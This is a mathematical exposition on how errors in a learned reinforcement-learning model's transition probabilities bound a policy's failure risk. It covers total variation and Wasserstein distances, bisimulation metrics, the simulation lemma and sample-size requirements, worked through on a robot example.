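$$1 - \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x)) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

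Delgrange and colleagues set the distance between any two different states in their learned discrete models to 1, so every Wasserstein term in their theory becomes a total variation term.

With other distances between states, either the total variation distance or the Wasserstein distance can be larger. In an example that Gibbs and Su cite, one distribution always gives 0 and the other gives $n$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise. For $n = 1{,}000$, the total variation distance is 0.001, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 because a probability of 0.001 must be moved a distance of 1,000.

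### Kullback-Leibler divergence and Pinsker's inequality

Many learning methods use neither distance directly. They fit a model by maximizing the likelihood of the data, which amounts to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the learned one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the robot, the divergence is

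$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.15 \ln\frac{0.15}{0.1} + 0.15 \ln\frac{0.15}{0.1} \approx 0.028.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.026, so the order matters. The divergence also violates the triangle inequality, so the divergence between the true model and the learned model can exceed the sum of the divergences from true to grouped and from grouped to learned.

Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a limit on total variation:

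$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. The robot's divergence is 0.028 nats, which gives a bound of 0.119, while the actual distance is 0.1. Because the bound depends on the square root of the divergence, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats. At 2 nats or more, the inequality is uninformative because the bound is at least 1 and total variation distance never exceeds 1.

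When a state consists of independent parts, the divergences of the parts add up to the divergence of the whole, as Gibbs and Su note. For example, ten parts with a divergence of 0.002 nats each have a total divergence of 0.02 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance of the whole is at most 0.1. Applying the inequality to each part and adding the results would give a looser bound of 0.32.

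#### Transitions missing from the model

In the learned chain, the robot has probability 0 of failing directly from Normal. Suppose the true probability is 0.001, and the true probability of returning to Normal is 0.949 instead of 0.95. The total variation distance is then only 0.001. But the KL divergence from the true distribution to the learned one is infinite, because it contains the term $0.001 \ln(0.001/0)$, which is infinite by convention. Pinsker's inequality therefore gives no useful bound on the total variation distance.

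The divergence from the true distribution to the learned one is infinite whenever the learned model omits a possible transition. A model that estimates probabilities by counting omits every transition that does not occur in the data, and these are likely to include direct failures. The divergence in the opposite direction, from the learned distribution to the true one, is about 0.001 nats. It is finite because the omitted transition has zero weight in the sum.

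### Two outcomes on either side of a failure boundary

Suppose the robot drives towards the edge of a loading dock. The learned model predicts that it will stop half a millimetre before the edge with probability 1. In reality, with probability 1, it stops half a millimetre past the edge and falls. With distances in metres, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001, because all the probability moves by one millimetre. The total variation distance is 1, because the event "past the edge" has probability 0 in the model and 1 in reality.

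The failure probability also changes from 0 to 1. Total variation allows for this change, but a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 makes the model look excellent. The dual form is still correct, but it does not cover this case because the function that equals 1 past the edge and 0 before it jumps by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance, so no finite $K$ bounds its slope.

Total variation has the opposite fault. If the edge were ten metres away, the same one-millimetre error would be harmless, but the distance would still be 1. Ferns and colleagues call total variation overly strong because two certain outcomes are at distance 1 unless they are identical. In a deterministic continuous system, a model that predicts every position to within a millimetre, but never exactly, would have the maximum total variation distance everywhere.

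Grouping states removes much of this problem. Over abstract states, the distance between two deterministic outcomes is 0 if they belong to the same group and 1 if they do not. No group may contain both failure and non-failure states, so an error that crosses the edge of the dock always changes the group and has distance 1. An error that crosses a boundary between two safe groups also has distance 1, which can make the allowance larger than necessary.

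#### Steep but finite slopes

Randomness can smooth out a jump in value. Gelada and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch based on the video game Pong, though they did not compute it from the real game. Two frames differ only in the position of the player's paddle. If the game were deterministic, the best achievable value would be a step function of that position, since the paddle either reaches the ball in time or does not. With random disturbances in the controls, the value changes gradually with the paddle's position.

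Suppose braking at the dock adds a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of one centimetre, to the robot's aim point. The failure probability then changes by at most about 40 per metre of aim, so a one-millimetre shift changes it by at most 0.04. The Wasserstein bound holds again, but with $K = 40$ rather than $K$ near 1.

For discounted values, Gelada and colleagues give conditions under which $K$ is finite. The reward under the policy must have a slope of at most $K_R$, and the next-state distributions from two states must be at most $K_P$ times as far apart as the states themselves. The value then has a slope of at most

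$$\frac{K_R}{1 - \gamma K_P}, \qquad\text{provided that } \gamma K_P < 1.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, small differences may grow by at most 11% per step. The paper describes its corresponding assumption as relatively strong. A failure reward also breaks the first condition, because it is discontinuous at the boundary. Total variation needs only bounded rewards.

#### Adding a safety margin

A Wasserstein distance can still limit the risk of failure if the operator adds a safety margin around the failure region. Gibbs and Su use the necessary argument to compare two probability metrics. Take the cheapest transport plan, with cost $W$. By Markov's inequality, the share of probability that it moves farther than $m$ is at most $W/m$. Everything else that ends in the failure region must have started within $m$ of it, so

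$$p(\text{failure}) \le q(\text{within } m \text{ of failure}) + \frac{W}{m}.$$

With $W = 0.001$ and a margin of five centimetres, the last term is 0.02. If the robot always stops ten centimetres from the edge in the learned model, its true risk at that step is at most 0.02. If it stops half a millimetre from the edge in the model, the bound exceeds 1, as it should.

### Bisimulation metrics

The dock example suggests choosing a different distance between states. Two positions a millimetre apart should be far apart if one means failure and the other does not, and positions at opposite ends of a warehouse should be close if the robot's prospects are the same in both. Ferns and colleagues defined such a distance for finite MDPs and called it a bisimulation metric. It satisfies

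$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big).$$

Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are close. The unknown $d$ appears on both sides because the Wasserstein distance on the right uses $d$ as the distance between states. A function that satisfies such an equation is called a fixed point.

An iterative procedure finds this distance by starting with $d_0 = 0$ for every pair of states and inserting each result into the right-hand side to get the next. The first round gives the difference in immediate rewards, and each later round adds the consequences of one more step. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution and the procedure converges to it. With a reward of $1-\gamma$ per step in Failed and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is below 0.01 after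 44 rounds. Two states have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

This metric takes the maximum over actions, so it is suited to comparing the best achievable values of two states. To evaluate a given policy, one drops the maximum and instead averages the rewards and transition probabilities over the policy's actions. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) states this version, which also has a fixed point.

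#### Why the metric limits value differences

Let $V_k(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted reward over the next $k$ steps, and $d_k$ the result of round $k$ for the same policy. With no steps left, all values and distances are zero. Now suppose that $|V_k(s) - V_k(s')| \le d_k(s,s')$ for all pairs. Then $V_k$ has a slope of at most 1 measured in $d_k$, and by the dual form its expectation after one step differs between $s$ and $s'$ by at most the Wasserstein distance. Adding the reward difference gives

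$$|V_{k+1}(s) - V_{k+1}(s')| \le |r_\pi(s) - r_\pi(s')| + \gamma\, W_{d_k}\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid s')\big) = d_{k+1}(s,s'),$$

where $r_\pi$ is the policy's expected reward. Letting $k$ grow extends the inequality to the full values.

Consider the two kinds of warning, which fail at the next step with probabilities 0.02 and 0.18. Suppose that both lead to another warning with probability 0.1, equally often of each kind, and otherwise to Normal. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.16 from Normal to Failed. In the policy's bisimulation metric, the distance from any state $s$ to Failed works out as $1 - V(s)$, which is 0.959 for Normal. The two warnings are therefore

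$$0.9 \times 0.16 \times 0.959 \approx 0.138$$

apart. Their failure values are 0.062 and 0.200, which differ by the same amount. In general the metric can be larger than the difference in value, because two states can behave differently in ways that cancel out in the expected reward.

#### Comparing two models

A safety bound requires comparing a state of the real system with a state of the learned model. The older approach puts both models into one large MDP and computes the distance between the states there. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines the distance directly between states of different MDPs. For a fixed policy, this distance bounds the difference between the policy's values in the two models. The paper also proves a triangle inequality across models, so the distance from the true model to the learned one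 is at most the distance caused by grouping plus the distance caused by sampling. An analyst can then treat the two errors separately, which the KL divergence does not allow.

#### Why it is hard to compute

Each round of the calculation solves a transport problem for every pair of states. A model with 1,000 states has about 500,000 pairs. A continuous system has infinitely many pairs, and each transport problem is itself infinite. Ferns and colleagues proved that the metric exists for continuous systems but found none of their methods for computing it satisfactory. Their proof assumes that rewards vary continuously, so they suggest smoothing jumps, such as the one at a failure boundary. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) concludes that the metric must be approximated by a trained function in continuous spaces. If that approximation is below the true metric anywhere,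 the limit on the value difference may not hold there.

The real system's transition probabilities are also unknown. Tao and colleagues estimate them from recorded data, using only states with enough samples and discarding every transition to other states. This is reasonable for choosing a simulator, as they did, but in a safety analysis it could remove a rarely reached failure state and the transitions into it.

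Delgrange and colleagues derive an upper bound on the metric's average over the states the policy visits, instead of computing the metric itself. The bound uses errors in single transitions and rewards, which are much easier to estimate.

### The largest distance and the average distance

Every state-action pair has its own distance between true and learned distributions, and there are two common ways to combine them. Write $D(s,a)$ for the distance at one pair, either total variation or Wasserstein. The largest and average distances are

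$$L_{\max} = \sup_{s,a} D(s,a), \qquad L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \xi}\,[D(s,a)],$$

where $\xi$ gives the long-run share of steps that the policy spends at each pair. The average is the transition loss. Gelada and colleagues point out that data from many regions of a large state space are often unavailable, which makes the largest distance impossible to measure. The average requires data only from where the policy goes, and it suits the gradient methods that train neural networks.

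The average total variation distance can be small even when the model is completely wrong about a state-action pair. Suppose a drone makes one decision per second and visits a certain state-action pair once in 10,000 steps. The learned model predicts that the drone will recover from a gust there, but it actually always crashes. The total variation distance at that pair is 1, the highest possible, but this adds only 0.0001 to the average. The drone still crashes about once every 2.8 hours of flight.

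An average of 0.0001 could also come from an unpredicted crash probability of 0.0001 at every step, which would produce crashes equally often. The average is therefore a fair measure of the danger over the policy's normal operation. It is a poor guide to the risk from a particular state, because a pair with visit frequency $\xi(s,a)$ can have a distance as high as $L_{\text{avg}}/\xi(s,a)$. For the drone's rare pair, this is $0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = 1$. When Delgrange and colleagues compare two individual states with the same abstract state, their bound similarly contains one divided by each state's visit frequency.

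The visit frequencies must also come from running the deployed policy in the real environment, as they do in the average used by Delgrange and colleagues. If an analyst instead drew states from the learned model, the average would leave out any error, however large, in a dangerous region that the model never enters. Changing the policy also changes the frequencies, which is why the average error rose at the junction.

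The largest distance between the learned and true models over all state-action pairs does not depend on how often each pair is visited, so a small value means the models are close even in rare states and under new policies. But the largest distance in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, since the distance may be larger at an unsampled pair. In a continuous system almost every pair is unsampled, so an upper bound requires an assumption that relates unsampled pairs to sampled ones, such as a bound on the system's Lipschitz constant.

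## How transition errors add up to an error in value

Total variation and Wasserstein distance measure a model's error in a single step, but a safety bound covers a whole run. The simulation lemma connects the two by bounding how much a policy's value can differ between two MDPs with similar rewards and transition probabilities.

### Deriving the simulation lemma

Fix a policy that acts on abstract states. At a concrete state $s$, let $r(s)$ be the true expected reward and $P$ the true distribution of the next state $s'$. For the abstract state $\phi(s)$, the learned model has expected reward $\hat r$, next-state distribution $\hat P$ and value $\hat V$. Suppose that at every concrete state the two rewards differ by at most $e_R$, and the true and learned distributions over the next abstract state differ by at most $e$ in total variation distance. If the bound $e$ holds for each action, it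 also holds under the policy, because averaging over actions cannot raise the distance above the largest distance for a single action.

Each value equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[V(s')], \qquad \hat V(\phi(s)) = \hat r(\phi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(\bar s')].$$

Subtract the second equation from the first, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat V(\phi(s'))]$, the learned value averaged over the true next states. The difference $V(s) - \hat V(\phi(s))$ becomes a sum of three terms:

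$$\big(r(s) - \hat r(\phi(s))\big) + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\hat V(\phi(s'))] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(\bar s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[V(s') - \hat V(\phi(s'))\big].$$

The reward term is at most $e_R$ in size. The middle term compares the average of one function, $\hat V$, under two distributions, so it is at most $\gamma e \rho$, where $\rho$ is the range of $\hat V$ (its highest value minus its lowest). The last term is the original difference again, one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference at any state, the last term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Hence $\Delta \le e_R + \gamma e \rho + \gamma \Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

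$$|V(s) - \hat V(\phi(s))| \;\le\; \frac{e_R + \gamma\, e\, \rho}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{for every } s.$$

Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the one-step errors over the whole run, since the weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### The robot's allowance

For the robot, $e_R = 0$ because the abstraction keeps failure states separate, and $\rho$ is at most 1 because failure values lie between 0 and 1. If the learned probabilities are within $e = 0.02$ of the true ones everywhere, the allowance at $\gamma = 0.9$ is

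$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02 \times 1}{1 - 0.9} = 0.18.$$

The upper bound on the failure value from Normal is therefore $0.041 + 0.18 \approx 0.22$, more than five times the nominal value. The bound from Warning is 0.31. Using the exact range of the learned values, 0.959, would only reduce the allowance from 0.18 to 0.173.

An operator who tolerates a failure value of at most 0.1 could not accept the policy on this evidence, even if the learned chain were exactly right. To accept it using this lemma, the operator would need an error below about 0.0065 at every state.

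### Origins and constants

The lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm explores an unknown MDP and needs to know when it has visited a state often enough to trust its estimates there. Their version starts from an error of at most $\alpha$ in each single transition probability and each reward. To keep the error in value below $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, they require $\alpha$ to be of the order of

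$$\left(\frac{\epsilon}{N\,T\,G_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of states and $G_{\max}$ the largest possible return in $T$ steps.

Their proof compares the probabilities of whole paths. It first sets aside paths that contain a very improbable transition, because an error of 0.001 matters little for a probability of 0.5 but can make a probability of 0.0001 appear 11 times as large. On the remaining paths, each transition probability is wrong by only a small factor, and these factors multiply over $T$ steps. The allowed transition error shrinks with the square of the tolerated error in value, so halving the tolerated error requires transition estimates about four times as accurate, whereas the recursive derivation requires them to be only twice as accurate. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), researchers had replaced the errors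 in single probabilities with a distance between whole distributions by 2003.

Published versions still differ in their constants. Here $e$ is always the total variation distance with the factor of one half. Lobel and Parr use the L1 distance, which is $2e$, and rewards between 0 and 1, for which values can range up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their transition term is therefore

$$\frac{\gamma\,(2e)}{2(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{\gamma\, e}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

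which agrees with the lemma above. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) has the same constant. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses total variation but has $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ in front, twice as much as necessary. For the robot, that constant would give an allowance of 0.36. The bound would be valid but needlessly high.

The opposite mistake is to put a total variation distance into a formula meant for the L1 distance, which halves the allowance to 0.09. Suppose the robot stays in Normal forever in the learned model, while the real robot fails from Normal with probability 0.02 at each step. The learned failure value is 0, and the true one satisfies $V = 0.9\,(0.98\,V + 0.02)$, so it is 0.153. The error is within the correct allowance of 0.18 but exceeds the halved one.

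### Failure within a fixed number of steps

A coupling gives a direct argument about the probability of failing within $H$ steps. It runs two random processes with shared randomness, so that each has the right probabilities on its own but the two agree as often as possible.

Start the real robot and a simulated robot in the same abstract state. While they are in the same abstract state, their next-state distributions overlap by at least $1-e$, so a suitable random draw sends both to the same next state with probability at least $1-e$. They stay together for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. If they do, either both have failed or neither has. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most

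$$1 - (1-e)^H \;\le\; H e.$$

Lobel and Parr derive the factor $(1-e)^t$ algebraically by showing that the overlap between the two distributions over states at each step is at least $1-e$ times the overlap at the previous step.

For $H = 50$ and $e = 0.02$, the allowance is 0.64, while the simpler expression $He$ gives 1, which is useless for a probability. The allowance grows quickly with the horizon:

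| Steps | Failure probability in the learned chain | Allowance at $e = 0.02$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.183 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 0.229 | 0.636 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 0.408 | 0.867 | Above 1 |

To keep the allowance below 0.05 over 50 steps, the error per step can be at most about 1 in 1,000. A controller that makes ten decisions per second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so keeping the same allowance for an hour requires an error per step of at most about 1 in 700,000. Shorter steps usually change the state less, so the error per step may also shrink, but it must shrink in proportion to the step length to keep the allowance constant over a fixed time.

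#### Rewards at every step

The allowance grows faster when the value is a sum of rewards. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, a wrong transition early in the run can affect all the later rewards. The standard finite-horizon bound that Lobel and Parr restate is, with exact rewards,

$$e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

For 50 steps and $e = 0.02$, this is 24.5 out of a possible total of 50. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this growth with the square of the horizon a major issue in learning models. The allowance for the failure probability doesn't grow with the square, because a probability stays between 0 and 1 however long the run lasts. Discounted values follow the same pattern, with an allowance proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the failure value and to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for a sum of rewards between 0 and 1.

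### Why the lemma overstates the error

The recursion in the lemma counts some probability more than once. Lobel and Parr point out that at every step it adds a share $e$ of the total probability to what the model has misplaced, although some of that probability is already in the wrong place. After enough steps, the misplaced share adds up to more than 1.

The coupling avoids this double counting for discounted failure as well. Let $D$ be the step at which the real and simulated robots first separate. If they separate before failing, their discounted failures differ by at most $\gamma^D$, and otherwise they don't differ at all. The difference in value is greatest when separation has its maximum probability $e$ at each step, which gives

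$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-e)^{t-1} e \;=\; \frac{\gamma e}{1 - \gamma + \gamma e}.$$

For the robot this is 0.153, so the upper bound from Normal falls from 0.22 to 0.19. Lobel and Parr prove a general version that includes reward errors, and show that no bound based only on $e_R$, $e$ and $\gamma$ can be smaller. For the failure value, the robot that stays in Normal in the learned model but fails with probability 0.02 in reality has an error of exactly 0.153, which equals the bound.

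The improvement is greater at high discounts. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.02$, the lemma's allowance is 1.98, while the tight formula gives 0.66. But the nominal value from Normal is 0.34 at that discount, and adding it to the tight allowance gives a total just above 1. Even the best possible formula of this kind therefore gives no usable bound.

#### Where the errors occur

Both formulas take the worst error found anywhere and apply it at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the lemma by a route that shows what this discards. Write $\delta(s)$ for the one-step error in expected value, $\mathbb{E}_P[\hat V(\phi(s'))] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(\bar s')]$. With exact rewards, applying the three-term equation again and again along the real system's run gives

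$$V(s_0) - \hat V(\phi(s_0)) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}[\delta(s_t)].$$

This is an equality, so no precision has been lost yet. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson gives a matrix form that instead follows a run of the learned model and measures each error with the true values. In both forms, an error's contribution is proportional to how often the run visits the state where it occurs and how much the misplaced probability changes the value.

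Suppose that the learned chain is exact in Normal but that the true probabilities from Warning are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 instead of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The largest total variation distance is then 0.1. The lemma's allowance is the product of $\gamma = 0.9$, 10 discounted steps, this error of 0.1 and a value range of 1, which is 0.9, so the upper bound from Normal is 0.94. The true failure value is 0.063, only 0.022 above the nominal one. The difference is this small because the robot makes only 0.46 discounted visits to Warning, each with an error of 0.052 in expected value, and the product of these two numbers and $\gamma$ is about 0.022.

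The same error can also change the value far more in one state than in another. If the learned model's only error is to put 0.02 too much probability on moving from Warning to Normal and 0.02 too little on moving from Warning to Failed, the true failure value from Normal is 0.048. If the error is in Normal instead, the true value is 0.176. The increase over the nominal value is more than 17 times larger in the second case because the robot spends most of its time in Normal. The lemma gives an allowance of 0.18 in both cases.

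*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* takes the tightness result to suggest that better bounds must come from training the model differently, but this holds only when the largest error is all that is known. An analyst who knows more can get a better bound from the same model, for example by averaging the errors over the states the policy visits or by computing the worst case over all models within the error limits.

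### The Wasserstein version

The derivation uses total variation only in the middle term. Suppose instead that the learned value has a slope of at most $K_V$ in some distance between the learned model's states, and that the true and learned next-state distributions are always within a Wasserstein distance $w$. By the dual form, the middle term is then at most $\gamma K_V w$. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so

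$$|V(s) - \hat V(\phi(s))| \;\le\; \frac{e_R + \gamma K_V w}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{where}\quad K_V \le \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

Gelada and colleagues prove this bound for learned models with continuous states. $K_R$ and $K_P$ are still the slope limits for rewards and transitions, but now they are those of the learned model.

The second inequality comes from bounding the value's slope as the number of steps grows. With no steps left, the value is zero everywhere, so its slope is 0. Each additional step multiplies the slope by at most $\gamma K_P$ and adds at most $K_R$ from the immediate reward. The slope is therefore at most $K_R(1 + \gamma K_P + (\gamma K_P)^2 + \dots)$, which is finite if $\gamma K_P < 1$.

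Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same bound for exact rewards by following the model's prediction error forward in time. Every step adds at most $w$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $K$, so the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$w\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

If a model is wrong by one millimetre per step and $K = 0.9$, the system damps disturbances and the accumulated error never exceeds 1 centimetre. After 50 steps, the error can reach 5 centimetres if $K = 1$ and about 45 metres if $K = 1.2$.

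Asadi and colleagues show that $K$ can be the smaller of the real system's constant and the learned model's. This is useful because an analyst can examine the learned model but not the real system's equations. Using the model's constant does not hide instability in the real system, because the model must also be within $w$ of the real system at every state, and a smooth model cannot be that close if nearby real states quickly separate.

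The constants must describe the system under the policy. If a policy makes a car brake on one side of a line and accelerate on the other, two states a millimetre apart can have very different successors, even if the car responds smoothly to its controls. Gelada and colleagues show that a policy that ignores the state has a transition constant no larger than the environment's. For other policies, the analyst has to bound the constant for the environment and policy together.

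#### When small differences grow too fast

If $\gamma K_P$ is 1 or more, the series for the slope diverges, so the derivation gives no finite $K_V$, and the value can be infinitely steep. For example, a machine's deviation from its track might double at every step, with failure when the deviation reaches one metre. The machine never fails if it starts exactly on the track, so its failure value there is 0. If it starts one micrometre off, it fails after 20 steps, and its failure value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. The average slope between these two starting points is about 120,000 per metre. If it starts one nanometre off, it fails after 30 steps, which gives a failure value of 0.04 and an average slope of over 40 million per metre.

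*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) analyses a similar case, in which the value satisfies only a weaker form of continuity called Hölder continuity. A change of $d$ in the state may change the value by up to a constant times $d^p$, for some $p$ below 1. If differences between states double at each step and $\gamma = 0.9$, $p$ is about 0.15. An error of 0.001 then contributes a factor of $0.001^{0.15} \approx 0.35$ to the bound, and making the model a thousand times more accurate reduces this factor only to about 0.13.

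The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Gelada and colleagues note that a system can violate it without its trajectories diverging, and that it isn't needed when every episode ends within a limited time, because the series then has finitely many terms. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) also shows that a little Gaussian noise in the system can make the value differentiable.

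A finite abstraction satisfies the condition if any two different abstract states are at distance 1, because the Wasserstein distance is then total variation and $K_P$ is at most 1. Delgrange and colleagues point out that the best constants for such a model can be computed in polynomial time. For the robot, the failure reward of $1-\gamma$ per step gives $K_R = 0.1$. $K_P$ is 1, because the robot never moves directly from Normal to Failed and never leaves Failed. Hence $K_V \le 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, and the allowance is again 0.18.

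### Choosing a policy with the learned model

So far the policy has been fixed. A designer might instead use the learned model to choose the policy, and ask how much worse the choice is than the best one available. Let $\hat\pi$ have the lowest failure value in the learned model and $\pi^*$ the lowest in reality, among policies that act on abstract states. Then

$$V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\pi^*} = \big(V^{\hat\pi} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi^*}\big).$$

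The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the learned model. The other two each compare one policy's values in the two models, so the simulation lemma bounds each by the allowance. The total is at most twice the allowance, or 0.36 with the robot's numbers. Lobel and Parr give this argument for rewards. Gelada and colleagues' bound for the learned model's optimal policy is also twice their bound for a fixed policy.

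The doubled bound limits regret, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one, but not absolute risk. If the best policy fails often, the chosen one can be within 0.36 of it and still be dangerous. To certify the chosen policy, the designer needs to apply the lemma only once, which adds 0.18 to the policy's failure value in the learned model.

Both uses require the error limit to hold for the policies being compared. Measuring the error only under an earlier policy is not enough, as in the junction example. The danger is greatest after optimization, because searching for the lowest failure value tends to select policies whose risks the learned model underestimates.

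## Learning transition probabilities from samples

The simulation lemma requires a bound $e$ on the model's one-step error, which has to come from data. For each abstract state, an analyst counts the recorded visits and how often each abstract state came next. If $N_F$ of $N$ visits to Warning led directly to Failed, the estimated probability of that transition is $N_F/N$. When the policy is not fixed in advance, the analyst keeps separate counts for each action in each state.

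These proportions alone cannot support a guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions. Its experiments show that a shield can violate its safety requirement if it treats estimated probabilities as exact. The paper's method learns a confidence set, a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with a stated confidence.

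### Intervals for a single probability

Each visit to Warning is like the toss of a biased coin that shows "failure" with an unknown probability $p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed proportion $\hat p$ can stray from $p$ in $n$ independent tosses:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge c) \le 2\exp(-2nc^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $c$ gives an interval with confidence $1-\delta$, which extends on either side of $\hat p$ by

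$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With two failures in 20 visits and 95% confidence, $c$ is 0.30, so the failure probability lies between 0 and 0.40.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity and makes no use of the fact that a coin has only two outcomes. The Clopper-Pearson interval does, by working with the binomial distribution directly. After $k$ failures in $n$ visits, its upper limit $p_U$ is the probability at which so few failures would be just barely plausible:

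$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The lower limit is the failure probability at which $k$ or more failures would have a chance of $\delta/2$. If $k = 0$, the lower limit is 0. For two failures in 20 visits, the interval runs from 0.012 to 0.317.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compare such intervals for use in verification. They find that Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrowest when the true probability is near 0 or 1, as the probability of failure in one step usually is. If the robot never fails in 1,000 visits, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.0037, while Hoeffding's is 0.043. Some popular intervals, such as the Wald interval, are unsuitable because they fall short of the stated confidence for some values of $p$. A safety bound needs that confidence for every $p$, since the true value is unknown.

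### A bound for the whole distribution

The lemma's $e$ is a total variation distance, so it bounds the error in the probability of every event at once. With $k$ possible successors there are $2^k$ events, one for each subset. The empty set and the full set always have probability 0 and 1, which leaves $2^k - 2$ events whose probabilities an estimate can get wrong.

Each of these events is again a coin toss, because the next state either belongs to the subset or does not. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by $e$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2Ne^2)$. One side is enough, because underestimating an event means overestimating its complement. Adding up the chances for all the events gives

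$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{TV}(\hat P, P) \ge e\big) \le (2^k - 2)\,\exp(-2Ne^2).$$

This is a bound by Weissman and colleagues. Starre states it for the L1 distance $\epsilon = 2e$, which turns the exponent into $-N\epsilon^2/2$. If the bound may fail with probability at most $\delta$, the number of samples must be at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln\big((2^k-2)/\delta\big)}{2e^2}.$$

### Making all the bounds hold together

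If the bounds for Warning and Normal each hold with 95% confidence, they might fail on different data sets, so the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, whether or not the failures are independent. An analyst who wants 95% confidence overall can therefore divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among the states.

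The robot has two states to estimate, because Failed is absorbing by definition. Each gets $\delta = 0.025$. With three possible successors and a total variation error of at most 0.02, the requirement is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(6/0.025)}{2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 6{,}851$$

samples from each state. If the grouping adds no error of its own, these samples justify the earlier allowance of 0.18, and the bound of 0.22 on the failure value from Normal then holds with 95% confidence.

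About one visit in ten to the Warning state ends in failure, so collecting 6,851 samples there would cause about 685 failures over some 130,000 steps. This would hardly be practical with a physical robot that breaks when it fails. A tolerance of 0.1 requires reducing the error to 0.0065, which would take about 65,000 samples from each state.

The table changes one condition at a time.

| Case | Samples per state |
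|---|---|
| Robot: 3 successors, 2 states, error 0.02, joint confidence 95% | 6,851 |
| 10 possible successors | 13,273 |
| 100 possible successors | 91,255 |
| Error 0.01 | 27,404 |
| Joint confidence 99.9% | 11,741 |
| 1,000 states to estimate | 14,620 |

Accuracy has the largest effect on the number of samples required, which grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving $e$ quadruples it. Each additional successor adds about 870 samples at this accuracy. Raising the confidence takes comparatively few extra samples, because $\delta$ appears only inside the logarithm. The number of states also appears only there, so going from 2 states to 1,000 only doubles the samples per state, although the total rises to more than 14 million.

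#### Separate intervals or one distance

An analyst could instead compute a Hoeffding interval for each transition and divide the 5% among all of them. For the robot, the six intervals of $\pm 0.02$ also take 6,851 samples from each state, because with three successors every event is either a single state or the complement of one.

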